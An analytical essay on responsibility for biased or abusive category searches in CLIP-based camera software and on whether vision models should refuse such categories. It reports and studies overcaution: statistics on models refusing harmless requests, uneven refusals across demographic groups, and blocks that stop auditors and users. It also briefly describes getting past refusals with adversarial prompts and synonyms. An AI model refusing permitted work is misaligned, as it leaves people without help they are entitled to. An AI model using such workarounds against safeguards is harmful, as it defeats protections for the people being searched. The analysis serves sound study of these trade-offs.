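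### The developer

Only the developer can change the model. A deployer can choose its category names more carefully and a vendor can block some of them, but neither can easily change what the model associates with the rest.

A fault in a widely used model also spreads. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) point out in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* that every application built on a biased AI service inherits the bias. The companies that built them may not notice until something odd happens, and even then may struggle to find out where in the chain the fault arose.

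Another argument is that, in fairness, a company that profits from wide use of its product should bear some of the cost of that use. Cobbe and colleagues object that companies offering AI as a hosted service reserve the right to change or withdraw it at will, but disclaim liability for what happens through its use. Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, made a similar complaint in 1996 about software companies that claimed strong property rights in their programs but denied responsibility for the damage they did.

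That argument works well for a hosted model, where the developer earns money from customers' requests, but less well for CLIP, which OpenAI gave away. OpenAI earns nothing when a shop uses CLIP to search its camera footage, although the release presumably helped the company's reputation.

Developers can reply that they can't foresee every category or judge every setting. Cobbe and colleagues call this the "accountability horizon", the point in the supply chain beyond which a participant can't see. A developer that hosts its model may see one or two links down the chain, and one that publishes its weights may see none. One of Widder and Nafus's interviewees compared himself to someone who makes pipe-making equipment that a customer uses to make gun barrels. He didn't see how he could stop the harm, "because I didn't make the gun".

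The first half of this reply is weaker than it sounds. In *Designing Responsibility*, an essay on failures in large organisations, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (2017) argues that not foreseeing a subordinate's particular mistake doesn't excuse an executive who should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. OpenAI couldn't have predicted that somebody would search a city's cameras for a "tweaker on a bike", but it could predict that people would type insults and crime labels, because its own researchers had tried them.

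The second half is stronger, because the same phrase can be harmless in one place and abusive in another, and the developer doesn't see where it is used. With open weights, the developer also loses nearly all control once it releases the model. It can fairly answer for the release itself, including how well it tested the model, what it warned people about and what the licence allowed. OpenAI did better on testing and warnings than on the licence, which allowed the uses the company had warned against.

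Keeping the weights private would have had a drawback too, because outside researchers found many of CLIP's biases by running the released model themselves. With a hosted model, they can test only what the developer lets them reach.

### The vendor

Someone has to build a search tool around CLIP before it can be used to search for people. The vendor that builds the tool decides how the search works and which words it blocks, as Verkada did. The vendor also knows more about the model than its customers do, and more about those customers than the model's developer does.

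Widder and Nafus's interviews offer some support for placing responsibility here. The engineers thought they had more control over a system's effects when it had fewer possible uses. Those working on general tools tended to see harm as something vague that could happen with any AI. A technical lead at a company selling virtual-reality services to the defence industry said the company always checked its buyers to some extent, so a "random Tom, Dick or Harry" couldn't simply start using its product.

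An Italian case prompted a similar debate about a platform's responsibility for what its users upload. Students posted a YouTube video of themselves assaulting a disabled person, and Google removed it two months later, when the police asked. A judge convicted three Google executives of violating data protection law, but an appeal court later acquitted them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises the debate. Critics of the conviction said that a platform can't realistically approve every upload and that making it try would threaten free expression. Defenders of the conviction thought it immoral to exempt Google from liability for damage that others suffered from its profitable business.

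The critics' practical point is weaker against a camera-search vendor. Software can check a five-word phrase before showing any results, and Verkada and Flock already do this. Blocking a search about other people's bodies also restricts expression much less than blocking a video.

But the vendor sees only the words, which don't reveal the user's purpose, so it can't tell the two "headscarf" searches apart. Some vendors don't even see the words. If the software runs entirely on a recorder in the shop's back room, the vendor may have no influence after the sale except through updates. Vendors also cite scale. The same technical lead said his colleagues had met most of their customers in person but wouldn't be able to as the company grew. This is a poor excuse, because a company that sells to more customers than it can check has chosen to do so.

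A more serious difficulty is the vendor's conflict of interest. Thompson argues that whoever oversees a risky organisation should be knowledgeable and independent, but that these requirements tend to conflict because the people who know most are often insiders. A camera vendor knows a great deal about its customers' searches, which is a reason to give it duties to prevent misuse. But it also depends on those customers for its income, which is a reason not to let it be the only judge of how well it performs those duties.

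### The problem of many hands

None of these arguments clears the other parties, which could be taken to mean that they all share responsibility. That conclusion has worried philosophers and political theorists for decades. Thompson (1980) observed that it is hard to hold any one official morally responsible for a government's decisions because so many contribute to them, a difficulty now known as the problem of many hands. He rejected two common solutions, blaming whoever is at the top and blaming the organisation as a whole. He argued for judging each official by what that person caused and could have done differently.

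Nissenbaum applied the problem to computers in 1996. The standard example is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. The causes included software errors, poor testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims of reliability and weak follow-up of accident reports. Any one of these failures alone might not have killed anyone.

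Machine learning increases the number of people involved. Cooper, Nissenbaum and colleagues note that companies now build products on pre-trained models that are also the work of many people. Cobbe and colleagues add that these people increasingly work for separate organisations, each controlling its own part, so often no single organisation is in overall charge.

Widder and Nafus's interviewees readily admitted that AI could do harm, but almost always thought that dealing with it was someone else's job, further up or down the chain. The sample was small, and all but one of the interviewees were men, so the study can't show how common this attitude is. The way software is built helps explain it. Engineers divide software into modules so that nobody has to understand the whole, and Widder (2023), in *AI supply chains make it easy to disavow ethical accountability*, argues that this also breaks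 up the knowledge they would need to judge the software's effects.

One interviewee did see how her work would be used. A client had asked her team for "object tracking", and when she looked through the videos she found garment workers on 15-hour shifts, whose breaks the software would record as doing nothing. Her team neglected the project until the client gave up. She acted because she had looked at the people in the videos, which most developers of a general model never do.

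### The moral crumple zone

When many people are involved, it can happen that nobody is blamed, or that the wrong person takes all the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which is designed to collapse in a crash to protect the driver. The operator becomes a "moral crumple zone" when, as the nearest person, they take the blame for something they barely controlled, which protects the technology's reputation.

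Her most recent example is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software failed to recognise the woman as a pedestrian, and the car's own safety features, which could have braked for her, were off while Uber's software was driving. The safety driver at the wheel was looking down. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges.

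Flock's agreement screen gives no error rate, and it sets the user up in advance as a crumple zone, the person who takes the blame when the system fails. Cooper and colleagues describe this as using the human user as a scapegoat.

But Elish's concept doesn't excuse a guard who types a slur, because it covers people who had little control over what the system did, and the guard had complete control over the word. It fits much better when an operator types something reasonable and the model's hidden associations distort the results. Elish also acknowledges that not every automated system creates a crumple zone. In the Therac-25 case, the operators had almost no way of knowing that the machine had malfunctioned, and the blame fell on the manufacturer after months of inquiry.

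### Whether sharing lets everyone off

The obvious objection to shared responsibility is that if everyone is responsible, nobody will act, and this does happen. Thompson gives the example of the commission that investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001, which deliberately avoided blaming individuals. Critics complained that it had adopted a "no fault" theory of government. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, a 2025 analysis of AI supply chains, describes a similar "nobody's fault" environment, in which each company can plausibly blame another.

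A simple calculation shows the danger. Suppose the developer, the vendor and the deployer each have an independent chance *c* of stopping an abusive search. The chance that it gets past all three is

$$(1 - c)^3$$

Three careless checks can easily let through more abusive searches than one careful check. If three independent checks each stop 80% of abusive searches, only 0.8% get past all three. But if the people running each check rely on the other two, and each check stops only 30%, then 34% get through, compared with 20% for a single check that stops 80%. These numbers are invented, and real safeguards are rarely independent.

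Under the same model, the carelessness excuses nobody, because an abusive search succeeds only if all three parties fail to stop it. Each could therefore have prevented it alone, which is the usual test of whether a failure was a cause.

Vendors and developers may also excuse themselves by saying that somebody else would have supplied the tool if they hadn't. Thompson replies that if this excuse works for one supplier, it works for all of them, and nobody is responsible for something that several people plainly did. He would treat a contribution as a cause if it would have been necessary had there been no other supplier. The excuse does matter for prevention, though, because a developer that withholds its model weights when equally good ones are already public may avoid contributing to harm without protecting anybody.

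*Faultless responsibility* goes further, proposing that everyone who contributed causally to a collective wrong should by default bear full responsibility for it, whatever they intended, unless there is a reason to override this. On that view, one person's responsibility doesn't shrink when others also contribute. This answers the objection, but it is too harsh as a theory of blame, because it would hold the photographers fully responsible unless they could show why they shouldn't be. It is more persuasive as a rule about who should pay compensation, because the victim wouldn't have to work out which company's mistake mattered. Cooper and colleagues favour a narrower rule of strict liability for those best placed to prevent the harm.

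Thompson's advice to describe the outcome precisely is more useful for assigning blame. It is hard to say who is responsible for "discrimination by camera search", but much easier to say who left a well-known slur off a blocklist, who bought the software without asking for test results, or who ignored the search log for a year. These are different failures by different people, and each person can be fully to blame for their own.

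For prevention, he recommends naming the people who must watch for faults in an organisation's structure and correct them, so that everyone knows whom to blame if they don't. He admits that this, ironically, adds more hands.

The duties also have to go to people who can perform them. Cobbe and colleagues objected on this ground to the draft AI Act's rule that a customer who puts a system to a new use can take on the provider's duties. The EU kept the rule. The original provider will have to share documents in some cases, but this only partly solves the problem.

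### Four questions and three cases

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes dividing responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm, with the organisation that uses the AI still primarily responsible. When a user types in the categories, responsibility could be divided in a similar way, according to who chose them, who could foresee the harm, who could prevent it and who gained.

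The first three questions roughly follow the conditions for blame. Gain is not one of them, because people can do wrong without profiting and profit without doing wrong. It matters mainly for deciding who should pay for safeguards and compensation.

| | A slur typed into a hosted camera search | "Criminal" run on downloaded weights | "Man in a black jacket" returns the wrong people |
|---|---|---|---|
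| Who chose? | The guard | The shop's programmer | The officer, who chose a lawful description |
| Who could foresee? | Guard, shop, vendor and developer | Programmer and developer | Vendor and developer; the police, if they asked for test results |
| Who could prevent? | The guard, the vendor's filter, and the shop through training and log checks | The programmer; the developer only before release | Vendor and developer by testing; the officer by checking the pictures |
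| Who gained? | The vendor, through its fees | The shop, if anyone | The vendor; the police, if the search works |

In the first case, suppose the filter misses the slur and the guard follows the people the software ranks highest. The guard is to blame for the search. The vendor is also to blame if the word appears on public lists of slurs, because its filter should have caught it. If the word is new, the vendor's only duty is to add it once it finds out. A shop that trains its guards and reads its logs has done most of what it can, but one whose manager ordered the search is more to blame than the guard. The developer's share is small, because the guard used its model through the vendor's software, and the vendor was much better placed to block the word.

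In the second case, a programmer at a shop downloads an open model, ranks the customers' photographs by their similarity to "criminal", and bars the top ten from entering. There is no separate vendor who could have blocked the word. The programmer chose the category, could have read the developer's warnings and could have stopped at any time. The owner who acts on the list shares the blame. The developer answers for releasing the model, and whether the release was justified depends on the warnings, the licence and whether similar models were already available. The developer would be much more to blame if it had advertised the model for spotting criminals. If the programmer later sells the tool to other shops, the programmer becomes a vendor and owes them and their customers much more than a warning.

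The third case reverses the order of responsibility. A witness describes a man in a black jacket, and an officer types exactly that. Suppose the model partly attaches "black" to the man instead of the jacket, so Black men rank too high whatever they are wearing, and police stop one of them. The officer chose a proper description and could not have known how the model would process it. The vendor could have tested for this before selling the product, and the police force could have insisted on seeing the results before buying it. The vendor and the force bear most of the responsibility, along with the developer if it knew of the fault and didn't disclose it.

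How much blame the officer deserves depends on what the picture showed. If the man was wearing a red jacket, the officer could see that the match was wrong and should have discarded it. If his jacket was black, the officer could not have seen that the system ranked other men in black jackets lower because they were white, and blaming the officer for that would create a moral crumple zone.

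## Whether models should refuse some categories

A model that refuses a category can prevent a harmful search instead of leaving people to assign blame afterward. The case for refusing depends on what is wrong with the category. Camera software that rejects slurs barely limits an honest guard, but if it rejected "man in a black jacket", police couldn't use it to search by that description.

### Four kinds of category

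Contested categories fall into four kinds: slurs, traits an image can't show, protected attributes such as race and religion, and ordinary descriptions that someone uses for a bad purpose. Some words belong to more than one kind. For example, "Muslim" names a protected attribute that a face can't show.

A slur both names a group and insults it. Refusing to sort people by a slur rarely blocks a legitimate search, because an operator with a good reason to look for members of the group can use its ordinary name. An operator with a bad reason can do the same, so the refusal doesn't prevent the sorting. It does prevent the insult and keep the model's associations with the slur out of the results.

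When an image can't show a trait, the objection is that any answer would be baseless. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), a report on the risks of an early GPT-4 model that could take images, calls such answers "ungrounded inferences" and gives the example questions "who is more dangerous?" and "what job does she have?" The objection applies to flattering labels as well as insulting ones, since a face is no better evidence that someone is honest than that someone is a criminal. But the potential harm varies. Searching holiday photos for the "coolest person", which Verkada forbids, does little harm, whereas a shop may throw out a customer whom its software ranks first for "thief". Whether an answer is baseless also depends on the picture, because a uniform can show what job the woman has. A rule based only on the typed word will therefore block some questions that have good answers.

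When a protected attribute is visible, a more accurate model can do more harm, because it can help someone who wants to harass a minority find its members. OpenAI tested how well GPT-4V recognised race, sex and age, then trained it to refuse most requests to identify them. It reasoned that even a model that worked equally well for every group could harm some groups more than others, depending on how people used it.

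Names raise a similar problem, because a model that identifies people correctly can threaten their privacy. When Agarwal and colleagues gave CLIP 100 celebrities' names as labels, it chose the right one for 59.2% of photographs, and with 1,000 names it was right for 43.3%. Nobody had trained it specifically to recognise these people.

A model has no grounds for refusing an ordinary description. A stalker may type "woman in a green coat", but so may a parent who has lost sight of a relative at a station. The objection is to the person searching, so the remedies are controls on people, such as access restrictions, case codes and having someone read the logs.

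| Kind of category | Example | Main reason to refuse | Would a more accurate model help? | Main cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slur | A racist insult | It demeans people | No | Moderators and auditors need the word |
| Trait an image can't show | "criminal" | The picture doesn't contain the answer | No | Blocks the cases where a picture does hold evidence, such as a uniform |
| Protected attribute | "Black man" | It makes discrimination easier | It reduces mistakes but may help a persecutor | Removes a detail from descriptions of suspects and missing people |
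| Ordinary description | "woman in a green coat" | None in the words themselves | No | Makes search useless for everyone |

### Refusal in a model that only returns scores

A contrastive model has no built-in way to refuse a category, so someone has to add one to the model or to the system around it. Verkada and Flock use query filters. The alternatives are to give the model a "none of these" option or to remove the concept from the model.

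A "none of these" option can be an extra label, such as "a person", that the software treats as a refusal when that label scores highest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a man's photograph has a similarity of 0.25 with "criminal" and 0.27 with "a person". If the software multiplies the similarities by 100 and converts them to percentages with a softmax, "criminal" gets 12% and the software gives him no label. Another man's photograph looks more like the crime pictures in the training data and has a similarity of 0.28 with "criminal" and 0.27 with "a person". "Criminal" then gets 73%, and the software gives him that label.

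Given the extra option, the model declined to label the man who fits its stereotype poorly and labelled the one who fits it well. A vendor would want this behaviour for a category like "yellow bus". For "criminal", it is arguably worse than having no refusal option, because the labels the model still assigns appear to have passed a check.

Removing a concept means changing the vectors. If *u* is a vector of length 1 that points in the direction of the concept, and *t* is the vector for a label, the software can subtract the part of *t* that lies along *u*:

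$$t' = t - (t \cdot u)\,u$$

If *u* is the direction of "criminal", the subtraction removes that label entirely. But "thief" points in a somewhat different direction. If the cosine similarity between the two words is 0.8, the subtraction leaves a vector for "thief" with a length of 0.6, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Cosine similarity ignores length, so the software compares each face with this remainder as if it were a full label. The remainder may still carry part of the stereotype, and an operator can also describe a mugshot without using either word.

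Removal can also have side effects. CLIP applied crime labels more often after Al Sahili and colleagues removed its directions for sex and race. And anyone who has the original weights can keep using them.

### Training a model to decline

Developers can train a generative model to refuse some requests, and OpenAI made an early large-scale attempt with GPT-4V. It trained the model to turn down requests to identify people, to judge traits such as age and race, and to make ungrounded inferences. Red teamers, who test models for harmful behavior, had found that early versions often produced stereotypes when told to choose between options and explain the choice. OpenAI turned such examples into training data. For instance, when someone sent a photograph and asked for the person's personality type, the model was supposed to give a short refusal.

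The finished model refused every request for an ungrounded inference in OpenAI's internal test. The company called this approach conservative and hoped that later models could answer low-risk questions about people.

A model trained to refuse a word may still accept other words for the same idea. *Modal Aphasia* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers trained image-generating models to refuse requests for feet, which stood in for a forbidden subject. The trained models refused most requests that mentioned "feet". The researchers then tried "secondary balance units", a rare expression for feet. One model refused it much less often than "feet", and the others never refused it. Developers can't test for expressions they don't know. GPT-4V had a similar gap, since it usually refused requests that named a well-known hate group but could miss obscure ones. Slang for people changes quickly,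 so a model trained to refuse current insults will probably accept some new ones.

A model can also give a cautious answer instead of refusing. *论文专题讲解:GPT-4o System Card* (2025), a Chinese-language guide to a later OpenAI model, explains that the company trained GPT-4o to refuse guesses about a speaker that the audio couldn't support, and to hedge its answers about traits that can be heard, such as an accent. With a photograph, a model would similarly say that a woman appears to be wearing a headscarf without guessing her religion. Hedging suits a person who reads one answer at a time, but it protects people less if a vendor's software reads thousands of answers and turns every "appears to be" into an alert.

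### What the published tests measure

In its system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI (2025) reports separate results for plain questions and for adversarial ones, which testers design to get past a refusal. It also reports how often the models comply with harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as translating the sentence "How do I build a bomb?"

| Test | o3 | o4-mini | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
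| Refused ungrounded inferences, plain questions | 99% | 95% | 95% |
| Refused ungrounded inferences, adversarial questions | 92% | 81% | 82% |
| Complied with harmless requests on other subjects | 84% | 81% | 86% |

An adversarial score of 81% offers little protection against a persistent user. If a model refuses a share *r* of such questions and every attempt is independent, the chance of getting at least one answer in *n* attempts is

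$$1 - r^n$$

If attempts were independent, at least one of five attempts would succeed 65% of the time with o4-mini and 34% with o3. Real attempts aren't independent, because some questions are much better designed than others. But repetition does matter, because a model may refuse a request once and accept it the next time. Datta and colleagues therefore sent each picture and editing request five times under identical conditions.

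These refusal scores also don't count unnecessary refusals, so a model that refused every question about every person would get 100%, although it would be useless for describing a photograph. The harmless requests in the last row come from a general safety test, so they don't show how often o3 would refuse to say that a woman in police uniform is probably a police officer. To find that out, a tester would have to mix answerable and unanswerable questions about the same pictures.

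More recent cards are less informative on this point. The vision section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests of disallowed requests that combine text and images, but doesn't mention guesses about people. Wizwand's *Multimodal Safety Evaluation on ChatGPT image input safety evaluations*, a table of benchmark scores, lists six subjects for OpenAI's tests of GPT-5 with images: hate, extremism, illicit content, attack planning, self-harm and erotic content. A hiring manager's polite request to pick out the applicant who looks reliable fits none of them. For newer models, tests from outside the company are better evidence, such as those of GPT-5.2 by Khazaie and colleagues.

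Making a model more cautious can greatly reduce its usefulness for a small gain in safety. OpenAI tested whether its models would pass requests to an image generator. The o3 model scored 98% for safety, compared with 96% for GPT-4o, but it scored 55% for accepting harmless requests, compared with 86% for GPT-4o. The requests were for pictures, so the percentages don't carry over to sorting people.

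*DUAL-Bench* (2025) measured how often models needlessly refuse requests that come with an image. GPT-5 models did so 7% of the time in the child sexual exploitation category and almost never in the privacy and intellectual property categories. The paper's explanation is that even well-aligned models react to broad signs of risk instead of judging what the user intends. Flock's filter seems to have made a cruder version of this mistake when it warned an operator about a "german shepard". The newest models may have improved, since OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessors to refuse harmless requests or add judgmental caveats.

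Models can also refuse more often for some groups of people than for others. *VISTA* (2026) showed six models pictures of people from five demographic groups and counted three kinds of refusal: blank answers, general disclaimers about judging by appearance, and explicit statements that the model would not describe the person. Four models refused at most 2.2% of the time for any group. The other two refused often, and most often for Asian people.

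| Group pictured | Phi-3.5-Vision | Qwen2-VL | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 64.7% | 50.8% | 1.6% |
| Hispanic | 60.5% | 41.4% | 1.4% |
| White | 58.3% | 36.6% | 1.2% |
| Black | 54.4% | 35.4% | 1.0% |
| Middle Eastern | 49.1% | 37.5% | 0.8% |

Whether a high refusal rate is good for a group depends on the question. People benefit when a model refuses to say whether they look dangerous, but not when it refuses to describe them to a blind relative. Datta and colleagues also found that requests to make someone look "gay" were refused more often than requests for "straight", and requests involving Asian and Hispanic identities more often than those involving Black or White ones. A model that accepts "straight" but refuses "gay" treats one orientation as normal and the other as sensitive, though a photograph is equally poor evidence of both.

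The language of a request can also affect whether a model refuses it. *MultiPriv* (2025), a test of how models handle personal information in images, found that GPT-5 and GPT-4o refused more often in sensitive categories, particularly when asked in Chinese about identity and social attributes. Phi-3.5-Vision often refused English questions about identity, health and finance. A vendor that tests refusals in one language could therefore misjudge the protection its customers get in another.

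### The missing gorillas

The best-known case of photo search refusing a category began in 2015, when the software developer Jacky Alciné found that Google's newly released Photos app had labelled pictures of him and a friend, who are both Black, as "gorillas". Google apologised and stopped the app from labelling anything as a gorilla.

Blocking the gorilla label was a quick response to a serious insult, but it didn't fix the cause. Two former Google employees told The New York Times (*Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas*, 2023) that the training images had included too few Black people and that too few employees had tested the feature before launch to catch the problem.

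Eight years later, the newspaper's reporters tried the app on 44 images of people, animals and objects. Google Photos found cats and kangaroos but no gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys. Apple's app failed in much the same way and returned a result for "gorilla" only when the word appeared in a picture, as on a roll of Gorilla Tape. Lemurs were the only primates either app could find. Google told the newspaper that the benefit of such labels "does not outweigh the risk of harm", and Apple declined to comment.

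Margaret Mitchell, who joined Google after the incident and worked with the Photos team, supported removing the label "at least for a while". She argued that people seldom need to find a gorilla, and that a single mistake repeats an old racist insult. This is a good argument for an emergency measure, but it is weaker after eight years because the block also stopped outsiders from checking whether Google had fixed the fault.

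Google says it improved the technology with more diverse images, and Vicente Ordóñez, a computer vision researcher at Rice University, speculated that both companies could by then tell primates from people. When The New York Times showed a gorilla to Google Lens, a related product, Lens didn't name the animal but brought up photographs of other gorillas. That suggests the software recognised gorillas, but doesn't show whether it would still have confused them with people.

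Blocking a label in one product also doesn't change how other products behave. A former Google employee said the company's Nest home camera mistook some Black people for animals during internal tests years after the incident, and that Google fixed the fault before customers got the feature. In 2021, Agarwal and colleagues found the same kind of problem in CLIP when they gave it the label Google had blocked as an option.

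It isn't clear whether the gorilla block still exists. In September 2024 Google upgraded Photos search to accept everyday descriptions and introduced Ask Photos, which runs on its Gemini model, so the 2023 test was of an older product. Museum of Failure's *Google PHOTOS*, an undated page, says the block remained "nearly a decade later". Shah (2026), in *Google Photos users frustrated by new Gemini AI search feature*, reports complaints that Ask Photos gives inaccurate results, so if a search for gorillas finds none today, the cause could be a block or a bad search.

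Google seems to block other words. Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026) relays a user's complaint that searches for "weed", "cannabis", "marijuana" and "joints" returned nothing, even in the classic search without Gemini. "Hemp" brought up the pictures, and "beer" worked normally. The user said cannabis was legal in the region, and the photographs were private. The story rests largely on one person's experience, but the block it describes has typical faults. Users can easily get around it with a synonym, and those who don't think of one are left confused by the empty results.

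### People who need the forbidden words

The gorilla case shows why auditors object to refusals. Someone who wants to know whether a model associates Middle Eastern men with terrorism has to give it the category "terrorist". Hamidieh and colleagues tested CLIP with words including "savage", "hypersexual", "delinquent" and the names of religions. If the models had refused those words, the associations would have remained, but the researchers could not have reported them.

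*Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that models with strong safeguards, such as GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, refused so many questions in existing bias tests that the tests no longer measured their biases reliably. It proposes a test in which the tester presents a photograph as a picture of the user and asks for something unrelated to appearance, such as a story, an explanation of a term or the answer to an exam question. None of the models refused, and biases still appeared. In GPT-4o's stories, for example, some jobs and university subjects went mostly to one sex.

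The method is clever, but it measures something slightly different from what a model would do if somebody got past its refusal. When a model writes a story about a nurse for a female user, the story shows a stereotype about jobs but doesn't show which of four faces the model would pick as the thief.

A platform's moderators have to find racist images before they can remove them, and the quickest way may be to search for the slur or the symbol. The model also has to be able to identify what the symbol means. GPT-4V could give the historical meaning of the Templar Cross but not its adoption by hate groups in the United States, so it would have been little help to a moderator looking for those groups. Erasing hateful concepts from a model would create such gaps deliberately. A filter outside the model is better here, because a vendor can switch it off for the moderation team and leave it on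 for the security guards.

Witnesses and the families of missing people describe people by race, so a search tool that rejected every racial word would discard details they supplied. A vendor could accept such words only in a longer description tied to a recorded incident, which would allow "white woman in a grey shirt" but reject "white woman" alone. This seems a reasonable compromise, but an officer could easily abuse it by typing "white woman wearing shoes", because the extra detail would exclude almost nobody.

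The needs of blind people are perhaps the most sympathetic case against refusal. In 2023 OpenAI worked with Be My Eyes, an organisation that makes tools for people with poor sight, on an app that describes photographs. By September, 16,000 testers were requesting about 25,000 descriptions a day. Many of them wanted to know what the people they met looked like, which sighted people can see for themselves. OpenAI decided to design safeguards that would let the app describe faces without naming anyone. These descriptions would involve much the same categories that OpenAI had taught GPT-4V to refuse for other users.

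Another objection is that a company's list replaces the public's judgement with the company's own. Google appears to block "cannabis" and allow "beer", which affects people in places where voters have legalised both. OpenAI said that whether models should infer sex, race or emotions from pictures was a fundamental question, and that it would engage the public on it. Legislators have since answered part of the question, notably through the European Union's bans, but no law covers "coolest person" or most slurs.

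This objection is a better argument for publishing the rules than for having vendors accept every word, because accepting every word would be a company's judgement too. Verkada lists the eight kinds of search it forbids, so a customer or a newspaper can dispute them. Google's users had to discover the cannabis block by searching their own photographs.

### Access by purpose or by verified user

In principle, developers could answer most of these objections by refusing the category to most people and allowing it to those with a good reason. They already do something like this for hacking. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, the public version of the model won't write working demonstrations of how to exploit a security flaw, and OpenAI plans to open more of the model's abilities to trusted users through a programme called Daybreak. OpenAI also trained the model to refuse a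 wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk.

A camera vendor could likewise give auditors an unfiltered version, let moderators search for slurs, and require a case number before it accepts a racial description. But verifying who users are doesn't show what they intend to do. Police officers are among the easiest users to verify, and they can harm the people they find more than almost anyone else could. The officers who entered ethnic slurs in Flock's system already had authorised accounts. Asking for a purpose adds little if the software accepts any text, such as "hehehe", though a case number that a supervisor can match to a real case is harder to fake.

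Auditors need permission from the company whose faults they hope to publish, and the company can refuse or attach conditions. Publishing a model's weights removes the need for permission, but it also gives everyone else the unfiltered model.

Verifying who the user is helps least with traits an image can't show. A moderator can have a good reason to search for a slur, and a detective can have a good reason to include someone's race in a description. But a photograph of a face doesn't show whether someone is a criminal, even when a detective is asking. The only sound reason to ask a model which face looks criminal is to test the model.
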